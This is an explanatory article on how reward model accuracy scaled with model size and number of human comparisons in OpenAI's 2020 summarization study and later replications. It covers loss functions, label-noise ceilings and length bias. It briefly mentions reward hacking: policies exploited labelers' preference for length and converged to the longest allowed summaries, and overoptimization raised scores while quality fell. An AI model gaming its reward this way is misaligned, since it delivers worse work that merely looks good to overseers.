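# How reward model accuracy rose with model size and human comparisons in OpenAI's 2020 summarization study

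## How a summarization reward model is trained and scored

A reward model is a language model modified to output one number that scores a response. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) found that a reward model predicts human preferences between summaries more accurately when it has more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and learns from more human judgements. Each doubling of the parameters added about 1.8 percentage points of accuracy, and each doubling of the judgements added about 1.1.

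The larger aim of OpenAI's study was to produce better summaries. A language model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in text that people wrote. If that text consists of human summaries, the model learns to imitate all of them, including the careless ones, and the training does not distinguish an invented fact from a harmless choice of synonym. People can often tell which of two summaries is better even when they cannot write down a rule for it. The OpenAI team turned such judgements into a training signal, a method now known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

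### The pipeline

The study used the TL;DR dataset, which contains Reddit posts and the short summaries their writers added under the label "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read"). After filtering, 123,169 posts remained, each with a summary of 24 to 48 tokens. The team held out about 5% of them for validation. About two thirds of the posts concern relationships, so the dataset covers a fairly narrow range of English prose.

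OpenAI started with language models in the style of GPT-3 and trained them further on Reddit posts and the summaries their authors wrote, producing a supervised summarizer. The team then collected comparisons, each a human judgement of which of two summaries of the same post is better. The summaries could come from the supervised summarizer, a later model or the post's own author. The team then trained a reward model to predict the outcomes of these comparisons.

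Only then did reinforcement learning begin. The policy, the model that writes the responses, starts as a copy of the supervised summarizer. It writes a summary, receives a score for the whole text, and an algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimization) adjusts it so that high-scoring summaries become more likely. The full reward for a summary y of a post x is

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

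where r is the reward model's score, π is the probability that the policy writes y, π₀ is the probability that the supervised summarizer writes it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Averaged over the policy's own summaries, the logarithm is the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy's outputs have moved from those of the model it started as. The penalty keeps the policy close to the kind of text on which the reward model learned, because under too much training pressure the score keeps rising while the summaries get worse (overoptimization). The team went around this loop several times, retraining the reward model on all the comparisons collected so far.

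### The reward model and its loss

The reward model begins as the supervised summarizer, so it can already process a post and a summary. The team added a linear head, which multiplies each entry of the model's last internal vector by a weight and sums the products into one number. The weights start out random. In the model with 6.7 billion parameters, the vector has 4,096 entries. According to *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024), a reproduction of the OpenAI pipeline, the head produces a value at every token, but only the value at the special end-of-text token counts as the score. The values at earlier tokens are almost always negative and have no meaning.

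For each comparison the model scores both summaries, and training lowers this loss:

loss = −mean of log σ( r(preferred) − r(rejected) )

Here σ is the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. (In the conference proceedings, Stiennon and colleagues print the formula without its minus sign. Minimizing that version would teach the model to favor the rejected summaries, so the omission is a slip.)

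Suppose the model scores one summary 1.2 and the other 0.7. The gap is 0.5 and σ(0.5) is about 0.62, so the model predicts that a labeler will prefer the first summary 62% of the time, or odds of about 1.6 to 1. The loss on this comparison is 0.47 if the labeler prefers the first summary and 0.97 if the labeler prefers the second. With a gap of 2, the model would predict 88%, and the loss would be 0.13 if it was right and 2.13 if it was wrong, so confident mistakes increase the loss most. Stiennon and colleagues interpreted the gaps between their own scores in the same way when they compared reference summaries. The ones they had removed for being too short or too long scored more than 0.5 lower on average than the ones they kept.

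The Bradley-Terry model assumes that the probability of preferring one summary to another is the sigmoid of the difference between their scores. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* calls the Bradley-Terry reward model the most common type. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the training as logistic regression on reward differences. It also proves that adding an amount that depends only on the prompt to the scores doesn't change any predicted preference, so a single score has no meaning by itself. After training, the OpenAI team shifted all scores so that the human reference summaries averaged zero, which left the predicted preferences unchanged.

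The team trained each reward model for a single pass through the comparisons, in batches of 64. Because the order of the data and the random starting weights of the head affected the outcome, they trained each model 3 to 10 times with different random seeds and kept the version that did best on a development portion of the validation data.

### Validation accuracy and what it leaves out

Validation accuracy is the share of held-out comparisons in which the reward model scores the human-preferred response higher. Random guessing gives 50%. The formal definition in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) counts a tie between the two scores as half a success.

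Accuracy depends only on the sign of the gap, so a reward model that separates two summaries by 0.01 gets the same credit as one that separates them by 5. Multiplying every score by ten would leave accuracy unchanged but raise the prediction in the worked example from 62% to over 99%. The rescaled model would be badly calibrated. When a model is well calibrated, about 62% of the comparisons to which it assigns 62% go the predicted way. The training loss penalizes false confidence, but validation accuracy does not measure it. The size of the score matters in reinforcement learning because the policy is trained to increase the score itself.

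Later work shows that a reward model can be accurate but poorly calibrated. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports that reward models predict about as large a score gap on comparisons that split human annotators as on comparisons where the annotators agree. This held even for reward models trained on every annotator's individual label. *WildReward* (2026) reports better calibration after fitting a two-parameter conversion from score gap to probability. Its reward model's confidence then differed from its actual accuracy by less than 3 points on average, and accuracy reached 87% on the half of the comparisons with the widest gaps. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) recommends such a conversion wherever a reward model has to supply a probability.

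Accuracy is also specific to the pairs used to measure it. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out that during reinforcement learning the reward model scores the policy's own outputs, and if these differ from the test pairs, the measured accuracy can be misleading.

### The people behind the labels

In an earlier OpenAI project on learning from human preferences, labelers had often given high ratings to summaries that the researchers thought were average. For the 2020 study, OpenAI hired about 80 contractors through the freelancing platform Upwork and two labeling services, Scale and Lionbridge, and paid them by the hour. New labelers went through paid training on a shared set of comparisons. For some comparisons, they immediately saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The team kept labelers who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough,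 and later dismissed the weakest performers.

Before reading the post, a labeler wrote down what each summary seemed to mean, which exposed ambiguities that someone who had read the post would miss. The labeler then compared the two summaries on a 9-point scale, from confident that one was better to confident that the other was. The loss uses only which side of the scale the answer fell on, so it discards the strength of the preference. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) finds that reward models trained on graded preferences are better calibrated and less confident where the preference is slight.

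Most comparisons were labeled once, by one person. To monitor quality, the team drew 10 to 20% of each labeler's questions from a shared pool, which let it measure agreement. Labelers agreed with each other 72% of the time in the training data. The researchers agreed among themselves at about the same rate, 73% plus or minus 4 points, on a subset where they had made many of the judgements, so Stiennon and colleagues did not attribute the labelers' disagreement to carelessness. Some pairs are hard to judge. In one example, about a bride dreading a trip to buy a dress, the first summary included something the post did not say, and the second was accurate but missed the main point. Four labelers preferred the first and three preferred the second.

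For pairs that enough labelers had judged, taking the majority of three labels raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. The team still chose to use its labelers' time on new comparisons instead of collecting more labels for each pair. Discarding low-confidence labels made the reward models less accurate, and leaving out the labelers with poorer agreement did not help.

### The label-noise ceiling

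Wrong labels in the validation set limit measured accuracy, because a reward model's correct choice counts as an error when the labeler chose wrongly. The label-noise ceiling is the highest validation accuracy a perfect judge could reach, and the 72% agreement rate is an estimate of it.

Assume that every labeler is right with the same probability p on every comparison, and that labelers err independently. Two of them agree when both are right or both are wrong:

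p² + (1 − p)² = 0.72

The solution above one half is p ≈ 0.83. A perfect judge matches the label exactly when the label is right, so it would score about 83%.

Label noise also makes measured gains in accuracy smaller than the true gains. If the reward model is right with probability a and the label is right with probability p, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, so measured accuracy is ap + (1 − a)(1 − p). Each additional point of true accuracy therefore raises measured accuracy by 2p − 1, or about 0.66, points. A measured gain of 1.8 points corresponds to a true gain of about 2.7 points, and a measured gain of 1.1 corresponds to about 1.7.

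The 72% is not necessarily the limit, because a model can agree with people more than they agree with each other. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022) showed this by simulation in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*. They trained a simple classifier on the labels of two noisy simulated annotators. The annotators matched each other with an F1 score (a measure of agreement from 0 to 1) of 0.58, and the classifier matched them with 0.67. Random errors by both annotators lower their agreement with each other, but a model that has averaged over many labels adds few random errors of its own.

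The assumption of equal difficulty is the weakest part of the estimate. In the OpenAI study, researchers agreed with each other about 65% of the time on the hardest comparisons, between two summaries sampled from the same policy, and about 80% on the easiest, between a model's summary and the human reference. Part of this noise lies within a single person. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had ten people repeat their judgements of chatbot answers after three days, and they chose the same side in 68.0% of 75 comparisons, but in only 17 of 29 where their original preference had been slight. Some researchers build this into their simulations: *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) makes a wrong label more likely the closer the two responses are in quality. Applying the formula to different agreement rates shows how much the correction moves:

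| Comparisons | Agreement | Estimated ceiling | True gain behind a measured 1.8 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardest, between researchers | 65% | 77% | 3.3 |
| Training data, between labelers | 72% | 83% | 2.7 |
| Easiest, between researchers | 80% | 89% | 2.3 |

Mixing easy and hard pairs can only lower the ceiling for a given overall agreement rate. In the extreme case, labelers would all agree on 44% of the pairs and toss a coin on the remaining 56%. They would agree 72% of the time overall, and a perfect judge would also score only 72%, because coin tosses are unpredictable. *TASTE* (2026), a dataset of preferences between graphic designs with five raters per pair, computes one of its ceilings similarly, treating pairs with a clear majority as fully predictable and split pairs as coin tosses, and gets 76.7%.

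The ceiling for the summarization labels is between 72% and 83%, and the three-label result suggests it is in the upper part of that range. If labelers disagreed only on pairs where the choice was a coin toss, a majority of three would agree with researchers no more often than a single labeler does. If all pairs were equally hard, and researchers erred as often as labelers, the majority would agree with researchers 78% of the time, close to the measured 77%. Another set of comparisons in the study supports this. Labelers agreed with each other 68.6% of the time and with the majority of a group of at least three others 74.4% of the time, which is what the equal-difficulty formula predicts for groups of three. The standard errors are around 2 points, so a moderate spread in difficulty would also fit these numbers.

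Independence is also doubtful because labelers can make the same mistakes. OpenAI's labelers tended to prefer longer summaries. When that preference leads two of them to the same wrong answer, they agree without being right, and a reward model that has learned the preference is scored as correct. In *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, Xu, Walder and Xu (2021) don't assume independence, only that one annotator being right never makes another less likely to be right. They prove that average accuracy then cannot exceed the square root of the agreement rate, which is 85% here. Their proof leaves out the cases in which both annotators are wrong. With only two options, those cases always count as agreement, and including them brings the limit for equally accurate labelers back to 83%. Shared mistakes therefore put the labelers' true accuracy below 83%, even though a model that imitates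 those mistakes could score higher than a perfect judge of quality.

The validation labels may also have been cleaner than the training labels. For each labeler, the team set a confidence threshold above which it expected labels to agree with researchers 80% of the time, and it used only validation labels above that threshold to choose between reward models. If the team also measured both trends on these filtered labels, the last row of the table gives the better estimate, and the true gain per doubling of parameters is closer to 2.3 points than 2.7.

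## The 2020 experiment and its two trends

Stiennon and colleagues measured both trends in a single experiment, which they report in one short paragraph and one plot. They trained reward models of seven sizes, from 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on 8,000, 16,000, 32,000 or 64,000 comparisons of Reddit summaries. The plot has a curve for each amount of data and covers 28 reward models if the team trained every size on every amount. In the plot, accuracy rises by about 1.1 points with each doubling of the comparisons and about 1.8 points with each doubling of the parameters. The plot also shows the accuracy of a single human and an ensemble of humans. The 6.7-billion-parameter model (6.7B) trained on all the data came close to the single human.

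The reward models started from supervised summarizers, which had started as language models trained on 200 to 300 billion tokens of general text. The size trend therefore includes whatever a larger model had already learned about English and summaries before it saw any comparisons, while the data trend concerns only the comparisons.

### What a doubling was worth

Stiennon and colleagues report the gains as "~1.1%" and "~1.8%", which could mean percentage points or relative changes. At 70% accuracy, a relative increase of 1.1% would be 0.8 points. They probably mean percentage points, because they use the percent sign that way elsewhere in the paper. They write that the preference for their models' summaries dropped by "~5%" after they adjusted for summary length. OpenAI's post about the study, *learning to summarize with human feedback*, gives the preference for the 6.7B model's summaries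 as 70% before the adjustment and 65% after it.

The paper contains no fitted equation and no standard error for either gain. Written out as a log-linear trend, the result amounts to

accuracy(N, D) ≈ accuracy(N₀, D₀) + 1.8 log₂(N/N₀) + 1.1 log₂(D/D₀)

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of comparisons, and N₀ and D₀ are any starting point within the measured range. Adding the two terms assumes that extra data helps a small model as much as a large one, which Stiennon and colleagues do not discuss.

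Going from 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons takes three doublings, which add about 3.3 points of accuracy. Going from 160 million to 13 billion parameters takes 6.3 doublings, which add about 11.4 points. Part of that difference arises because the experiment increased the parameters 81-fold and the data only 8-fold.

Doubling the parameters raised accuracy about as much as 1.8/1.1, or about 1.6, doublings of the data, which is roughly a tripling. Starting from 64,000 comparisons, the team could have doubled the size of the reward model or collected about 135,000 more comparisons for the same expected gain. The existing comparisons had taken thousands of hours of labeling. A larger reward model would have required a larger policy too, because the team kept the two the same size, and reinforcement learning at 6.7B parameters took about 320 GPU-days.

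If the trends held, gaining five more points of accuracy would take either 4.5 doublings of the data, to about 1.5 million comparisons, or 2.8 doublings of model size, from 6.7 billion parameters to about 46 billion. The data estimate is sensitive to small errors in the gain per doubling. Rounding alone means the true gain could be anywhere between 1.05 and 1.15 points, which puts the estimate between 1.3 and 1.7 million comparisons, and a true gain of 0.9 points would raise it to 3 million. The estimate also extends the trend 23-fold beyond the largest dataset, although the trend was measured over only an 8-fold range.

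The log-linear size trend cannot continue indefinitely because label noise limits accuracy, with an upper estimate of 83% for the ceiling. Starting from about 71% at 6.7B parameters, the trend would reach 83% at around 700 billion parameters, so it would have to flatten before then.

### The size trend in the study's other tests

The team also measured how often its 1.3B and 6.7B reward models agreed with labelers on pairs of summaries written by the same model, which provides a partial check on the size trend. Going from 1.3B to 6.7B takes 2.4 doublings, so the trend implies a gain of 4.3 points.

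| Summaries compared | 1.3B reward model | 6.7B reward model | Gain | Agreement between labelers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit, 1.3B supervised summarizer | 65.8% | 70.8% | 5.0 | 68.6% |
| Reddit, 6.7B supervised summarizer | 67.5% | 69.7% | 2.2 | 70.8% |
| Reddit, 6.7B policy after reinforcement learning | 57.4% | 62.3% | 4.9 | 60.4% |
| News, 6.7B summarizer trained on news | 64.8% | 66.5% | 1.7 | 66.9% |

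The last row differs from the main text of the paper, which lists the 1.3B model's accuracy on news articles as 62.4%, implying a gain of 4.1 points for the larger model. In the appendix, the 1.3B reward model scores 64.8%, and 62.4% is the score for always choosing the longer summary. The number in the main text probably came from the wrong column. If so, the larger model gained less than half of what the trend implies on news articles. Neither reward model had been trained on comparisons of news summaries.

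The unweighted average gain on the three Reddit sets is 4.0 points, close to the predicted 4.3. But the second set has the most comparisons and the smallest gain, so weighting the sets by their precision lowers the average to about 3.2 points, with a standard error of about 0.9. The standard error accounts for both reward models judging the same pairs and often making the same choice. The tables are compatible with the trend, but they would also fit a gain of 1 point per doubling of model size.

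Larger models became more reliable judges only after training on comparisons. As a baseline, the team tested supervised summarizers without this training, counting the summary to which the model assigned the higher probability as its choice. Going from the 1.3B to the 6.7B summarizer changed agreement with labelers by +3.2, −0.2 and −0.7 points on the Reddit sets and +1.9 on news. The larger summarizer agreed with labelers only 61.9% of the time on its best set and less than half the time on two others.

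In every row of the table, the 6.7B reward model agreed with a labeler about as often as a second labeler did. An ensemble of at least three labelers agreed with an individual labeler about 3.5 percentage points more often than the reward model did on each of the first two sets.

### Altered summaries

Average accuracy can hide specific weaknesses, so the team built pairs in which one text should clearly be better and recorded how often each reward model scored that text higher.

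| Text intended to be better | Text intended to be worse | 1.3B | 6.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original summary | Same summary with people's roles reversed | 93.1% | 97.4% |
| First three sentences of the post | Same sentences shuffled | 68.1% | 75.5% |
| Three random sentences, in order | Same sentences shuffled | 60.8% | 76.1% |
| Post's title | Random title | 97.4% | 98.5% |
| Post's title | Random title from the same forum | 98.8% | 97.2% |
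| Post's title | Same title repeated twice | 84.6% | 58.4% |
| Human reference | Reference plus "What should I do?" | 34.3% | 74.5% |
| Human reference | First two sentences of the post | 71.0% | 73.8% |
| Human reference | First three sentences of the post | 63.0% | 56.4% |
| Human reference | Three random sentences | 69.5% | 59.5% |

The larger model did better on six of the ten tests and worse on four. It improved most on a test in which the team added the question "What should I do?" to summaries of posts from a forum where people tell embarrassing stories and don't ask for advice. The smaller 1.3B model scored the summary with the irrelevant question higher about two thirds of the time. Many training posts do ask for advice, so the smaller model may have learned to give higher scores to summaries that end with such a question, whatever the post is about.

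The clearest failure involved repeated titles. Readers can easily see that repeating a title adds no information, but the 6.7B model scored the single title higher only 58.4% of the time, compared with 84.6% for the 1.3B model. The larger model also did worse at comparing the human reference with three sentences copied from the post.

In all three cases the worse text is longer, or probably longer, since the reference summaries have at most 48 tokens. A stronger preference for length would explain only part of the pattern, because the irrelevant question also makes a summary longer, and the larger model improved by 40 points there. Some of these swings could also come from the random seed, since the team reports only one reward model of each size.

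### The bias toward longer summaries

A test with human edits measures the length bias more directly. Labelers rewrote summaries to improve them, and other labelers compared the two versions without knowing which was edited. In the main text, the 6.7B model scores the edited version higher 82.8% of the time and humans choose it 84.1% of the time. The appendix gives slightly different figures for the same test, 83.7% and 85.6%. The figures below come from the appendix, which separates the edits by length for both model sizes.

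The 6.7B model scored the edited summary higher 89.2% of the time when the edit made it longer, close to the human rate of 88.6%. For edits that shortened the summary, the model's rate was only 66.0%, compared with 76.2% for humans. The 1.3B model's rate on the shortening edits was 63.6%, so the larger model closed only 2.4 points of the 12.6-point gap with humans. The overall averages are still close to the human rate because only about a quarter of the edits shortened the summary.

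The reward models' agreement with the second labeler on individual edits rose from 75.4% at the smaller size to 76.7% at the larger. This 1.3-point gain is well below the 4.3 points that the trend implies, although edited pairs are a special kind of comparison.

Some of the bias came from the labelers, who preferred longer summaries. On news articles, they preferred the longer summary 62.4% of the time, so the 6.7B reward model's 66.5% agreement with them was only about 4 points better than always choosing the longer one. The policies exploited this preference, and OpenAI reports that they converged to the longest length allowed.

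Later developers have tried to train this bias toward longer answers out of their reward models, sometimes overcorrecting. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. They paired an incorrect answer with a correct one of similar length (about 180 words) and then with a padded version of the correct answer (about 480 words). An older reward model performed at chance when the answers were similar in length but usually chose the correct answer once it was padded. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, had the opposite bias and became less accurate when the correct answer was padded. All five models had a statistically significant length bias in one direction or the other.

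### Limits of the original measurement

The experiment tested one family of language models on one task, summarizing posts that were mostly about relationships. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* later repeated the pipeline openly, but on the same kind of posts.

The reported accuracies also describe tuned models. Besides keeping the best of 3 to 10 random seeds, the team tried at least seven learning rates. It excluded the 1,913 development posts from the paper's evaluations, so reuse of the same data should not have inflated the results. However, models trained with more seeds would still tend to score higher. If results are normally distributed, the best of ten runs lies on average 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of three lies 0.8 above it. With a standard deviation of one point between seeds, a model with ten attempts could gain about 0.7 points over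 a model with three, which is more than half the gain from doubling the data. Stiennon and colleagues do not report how many seeds they used for each model size or amount of data.

Reward models given more data also trained for longer. With a single pass in batches of 64, a model with 8,000 comparisons received 125 updates and a model with 64,000 received 1,000. Further passes might have helped the models with little data, or made them overfit. The study did not test this, so the 1.1-point gain combines the effects of new comparisons and more training.

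The comparisons drew on a changing set of models. The team said it had no systematic plan for which policies to sample from and chose what seemed best at the time. The batches in the appendix add up to about 64,700 comparisons. About 44% include the human reference as one of the summaries. Another 26% pair two summaries from the same early supervised summarizer, and 13% pair two summaries from the same policy after reinforcement learning, the kind of pair on which people agree least. To check whether labelers' standards drifted over the months, the team kept including comparisons between supervised summaries and human references, and the results stayed roughly constant.

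This history matters for the data trend because the paper does not explain how the team picked the smaller training sets. About the first 10,800 comparisons all involve a single summarizer with 750 million parameters. If the set of 8,000 came from the start of the project, the larger sets added variety as well as quantity, and doubling the data with more comparisons of the early kind might have raised accuracy by less than 1.1 points. Random subsets would avoid this problem. The experiment varied only the number of training pairs. In NeurIPS's *Learning to summarize with human feedback* (2020), the paper's published conference reviews, one reviewer asked for more analysis of how the pairs' quality and diversity affect the reward model.

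The paper also does not specify whether the scaling plot uses the high-confidence filter that the team applied when selecting reward models. That filter would make the measured gains larger. If labelers agreed 80% of the time on the plot's comparisons and 70% of the time on the Reddit sets in the table above, a gain of 4.3 points in the plot would shrink to about 3.5 in the table. That is close to the weighted average of 3.2, so the filter could explain the difference, although chance could too.

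### Why filtering the training labels did not help

The data trend helps explain why discarding low-confidence labels made the reward models worse. Removing half of the comparisons lowers accuracy by about 1.1 points, so a filter that strict only helps if the better labels raise accuracy by more than that. Collecting three labels for each pair involves a similar tradeoff. With a fixed number of labels, it would have left a third as many pairs, which would have lowered accuracy by about 1.7 points, but the majority labels agreed with researchers 5 points more often.

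Filtering helps when the labels are bad enough. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) gathered millions of public preference pairs from more than 40 sources. Adding 12 million uncurated pairs did not improve the initial reward model, while adding curated pairs improved it steadily. In a smaller test, human filtering raised the average benchmark score by 2.3 points over the initial model, and filtering by language models alone raised it by 0.1.

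The difference probably comes from how often the weak labels were wrong. In the OpenAI study, even the least proficient labelers agreed with researchers about 65% of the time on the hardest comparisons, so their labels were still somewhat informative. The Skywork team improved its reward models by swapping the preferred and rejected responses in discarded pairs, which suggests that many of those labels were wrong more often than right. More labels of that kind would make a reward model worse. The gain of 1.1 points per doubling therefore applies to comparisons from paid, trained and monitored labelers, and OpenAI's experiment gives no estimate for cheaper comparisons.

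## Repeat measurements on human preference data

*The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* reports the closest repeat of the size trend. Its team trained reward models on 92,858 of OpenAI's released summary comparisons, starting from three sizes of Pythia, a family of open language models, and using four random seeds for each size. Average validation accuracy was 62.8% at 1B parameters, 66.9% at 2.8B and 68.9% at 6.9B.

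Accuracy rose by 2.8 points per doubling of model size from 1B to 2.8B parameters (about 1.5 doublings), and by 1.5 points per doubling from 2.8B to 6.9B. Over the whole range, the gain was 2.2 points per doubling, slightly above the 1.8 in the 2020 experiment. Accuracy varied by only 0.2 to 0.4 points between seeds, so random variation in training does not explain the slowdown.

The learning rate might explain part of the difference. OpenAI tuned the rate for its models, while the reproduction team used a single rate for all sizes. If that rate suited the 1B model worst, it would exaggerate the gain from the 1B model to the next size. Another sign that the 1B model was unusually weak is that it agreed with the choices of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI chatbot model, only about 40% of the time, which is worse than chance. The two larger models did so 72.6% and 76.7% of the time.

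The validation set is also harder than the training set. The training comparisons pair summaries from 47 combinations of sources, and the validation comparisons from 241, so the reward models had to judge many kinds of pair they had never seen. Accuracy depended heavily on the batch of labels. The 1B model ranged from 50.8% to 77.1% across 16 batches, and the 6.9B model from 63.4% to 77.1%. The 6.9B model was 14.5 points better on the 1B model's worst batch and 2.6 points worse on the 1B model's best batch. The gain per doubling of model size could therefore have been anywhere from −0.9 to 5.2 points if measured on a single batch.

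### Where the extra accuracy appeared

The reproduction also breaks accuracy down by the labeler's rating on OpenAI's 9-point scale. The team was puzzled that the reward models did well on pairs rated 1, which they took to mean very low confidence. But 1 and 9 are the two ends of the scale, where the labeler was sure that one summary or the other was better. Averaging the matching ratings on each side gives a regular pattern:

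| Labeler's preference | 1B | 2.8B | 6.9B | Gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest (1 and 9) | 69.4% | 75.1% | 78.0% | 3.1 |
| Strong (2 and 8) | 63.9% | 69.9% | 71.1% | 2.6 |
| Moderate (3 and 7) | 60.2% | 64.6% | 66.5% | 2.3 |
| Slight (4 and 6) | 57.2% | 56.8% | 58.5% | 0.5 |

Larger reward models were more accurate than smaller ones mainly on pairs where the labelers were sure of their choice, and hardly at all where they barely had a preference. Noisy labels would produce this pattern, because no model can learn to predict a choice that is close to random. The measured gain from model size therefore also depends on the mix of easy and hard pairs in the validation set.

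Learning curves from 2022 on the same summary comparisons fit a straight line less well. They show a fairly sharp change in behavior between reward models with a few hundred million parameters and those with a few billion, which makes simple predictions from size difficult. OpenAI's seven model sizes span this range, so its gain of 1.8 points per doubling of model size could be an average of larger gains within the range and smaller ones outside it.

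### Other comparisons, 2021 to 2024

In 2021 OpenAI measured both trends again on answers from WebGPT, a model that answers questions by searching the web. Each doubling of the comparisons added about 1.8 points of accuracy and each doubling of the parameters added only 0.4, whereas in the summarization study doubling the parameters had added more.

Conversations gave a similar ranking. HH-RLHF is a dataset in which crowdworkers talked to a chatbot and chose between two answers at each turn, looking for the more helpful answer in some conversations and the more harmful one in others. For reward models trained on the helpfulness comparisons in 2022, accuracy roughly followed

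accuracy ≈ 0.72 + 0.007 log(P/10¹¹) + 0.015 log(D/80,000)

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of comparisons. The logarithms are natural, since the accompanying calculations put log(64) at about 4.2. A doubling multiplies the coefficients by 0.69, so it adds about 0.5 points for parameters and 1.0 for comparisons. The data gain almost matches the 1.1 points for summaries, but the size gain is less than a third of the 1.8. The models ranged from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, and they had already trained on comparisons built from web forums and Wikipedia before they saw any from HH-RLHF. That earlier training may have given the smaller models some of what they would otherwise have lacked.

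Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, varied the amount of data in four public datasets, using models of 350 million to 7 billion parameters. The gains from more data were largest on SafeRLHF, a dataset about the safety of chatbot answers, where each doubling added 2.4 to 4.7 points. On HH-RLHF, 10 to 25% of the comparisons were enough to reach 95% of the final accuracy. On all four datasets, the 7B models gained less from a doubling than the smaller models did. This contradicts the assumption that extra data helps models of every size equally, which is needed to add the two trends together.

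More data also did little for accuracy outside the training distribution. On most parts of RewardBench, a general test for reward models, enlarging the dataset did not improve accuracy and sometimes reduced it. In one case, a model trained on 10,000 comparisons from SafeRLHF scored higher than one trained on 140,000 from HH-RLHF. For a developer training a reward model for a new task, the choice of dataset mattered more than doubling its size several times.

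### Larger models and datasets since 2025

The largest test of scaling so far used votes from the question-and-answer site StackExchange instead of hired labelers. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, paired answers to the same question and treated the one with more net votes as preferred, which gave about 15 million comparisons. They trained reward models with 1.5B, 7B and 72B parameters and tested them on other people's benchmarks. They sorted the tests into three categories:

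- Adversarial tests pair a good response with one that has a deliberate flaw, such as an inserted factual error or a well-written answer to a different question.
- Objective tests pair a correct answer with an incorrect one, in coding, mathematics, factual knowledge and following instructions.
- Subjective tests ask which response someone preferred. The judges were users of Chatbot Arena (a site where people compare two anonymous chatbots), trained annotators, and GPT-4.

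On the adversarial tests, the loss fell steadily with more data at every model size. The 1.5B model did not improve on any of the objective tests. The 7B model improved slightly on two and got worse on some of the harder ones, while the 72B model improved on all of them. On the subjective tests, the loss soon leveled off or rose as training continued, and the 72B model did no better than the 7B model.

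Wang and colleagues attribute the subjective result partly to style. Early in training, their model correctly judged 82% of held-out pairs in which people had preferred the longer answer, but only 57% of those in which they had preferred the shorter one. With more training, it became as accurate on the second group as on the first and relied less on length. GPT-4 and many Chatbot Arena users favor longer answers with more formatting, so a model that stops rewarding these features scores lower on tests based on their judgments. When the team corrected for style, the 72B model beat the 7B model on two of the three subjective tests.

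Style cannot be the whole reason, because the correction made little difference on the test labeled by trained annotators, where the loss also did not fall with more data. Even after the correction, more training data did not help on any of the subjective tests, and the team leaves the reason open.

A better explanation is that the votes predicted the other judges' preferences poorly. On held-out StackExchange pairs, accuracy did rise with both data and model size. Those votes are subjective too, so larger models and more comparisons help predict subjective preferences when the training and test labels come from the same people. OpenAI measured its two trends under that condition. In *WorldPM*, the transfer from one group's preferences to another's did not improve.

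*Skywork-Reward-V2* supports this reading with results on the same Chatbot Arena benchmark. The Skywork team trained on 26 million curated pairs, most of them chatbot answers. Reward models built on Qwen3 language models had an accuracy of 65.3% at 0.6B parameters, 67.6% at 1.7B, 69.5% at 4B and 70.6% at 8B, a gain of 1.4 points per doubling of model size. Those built on Llama models reached 66.6% at 1B, 69.1% at 3B and 77.3% at 8B, or 3.6 points per doubling. So accuracy on this benchmark does rise with model size, at least up to 8B. Some of the public training pairs may closely resemble the test, which would raise the scores.

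Adding uncurated pairs had not helped the Skywork team, but adding curated ones did, and the largest gains came in the final stage, which added the most pairs. Quality mattered too. In a preliminary run, an 8B model trained on only 1.8% of a 16-million-pair mixture outperformed the previous best open reward model, which had 70B parameters. *GRAM-R²* (2025) tested a generative reward model, which writes out a verdict instead of producing a score, and reports diminishing returns from more data, with the clearest gains before 1.5 million training examples and smaller ones up to 2.5 million.

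Above 8B parameters, the gains on human preferences have been small. Wang and colleagues also trained 7B and 72B reward models directly on three ordinary preference datasets, without the StackExchange data. On Chatbot Arena preferences, the 72B models were 0.2, 1.2 and 2.1 points more accurate than the 7B models, which is at most 0.6 points per doubling. The gains were 6.6 to 11.0 points on a test of factual knowledge, but only −1.1 to 0.9 points on mathematics. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) likewise finds only marginal gains for reward models that produce scores, up to 70B, and better scaling for generative ones. That comparison includes models from different developers, so training data differ along with size.

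Smaller reward models still improve with size. In *WildReward*, which learns from users' reactions in real conversations, the 8B model consistently beat the 4B one. *SoliReward* (2025) reports a similar pattern in reward models for generated video. Going from 1B to 8B brought gains of up to 5 points on unfamiliar videos, but going from 8B to 14B added little. The score gap between good and bad videos also shrank at 14B, which may mean the largest model had begun to overfit.

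The table collects the gains in percentage points. A dash means that the experiment gives no comparable figure.

| Preferences tested | Source | Model sizes | Training comparisons | Gain per doubling of parameters | Gain per doubling of comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | Stiennon and colleagues | 160M–13B | 8,000–64,000 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| Reddit summaries | *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* | 1B–2.8B | 92,858 | 2.8 | – |
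| Reddit summaries | *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* | 2.8B–6.9B | 92,858 | 1.5 | – |
| Answers from web search | WebGPT | 760M–175B | up to about 16,000 | 0.4 | 1.8 |
| Helpfulness in conversation | HH-RLHF, 2022 | 13M–52B | up to about 90,000 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Safety of chatbot answers | Shen and colleagues | 350M–7B | up to about 30,000 | – | 2.4–4.7 |
| Chatbot Arena | Wang and colleagues | 7B–72B | 7,000, 100,000 and 800,000 | 0.1–0.6 | – |
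| Chatbot Arena, Qwen3 models | *Skywork-Reward-V2* | 0.6B–8B | 26 million | 1.4 | – |
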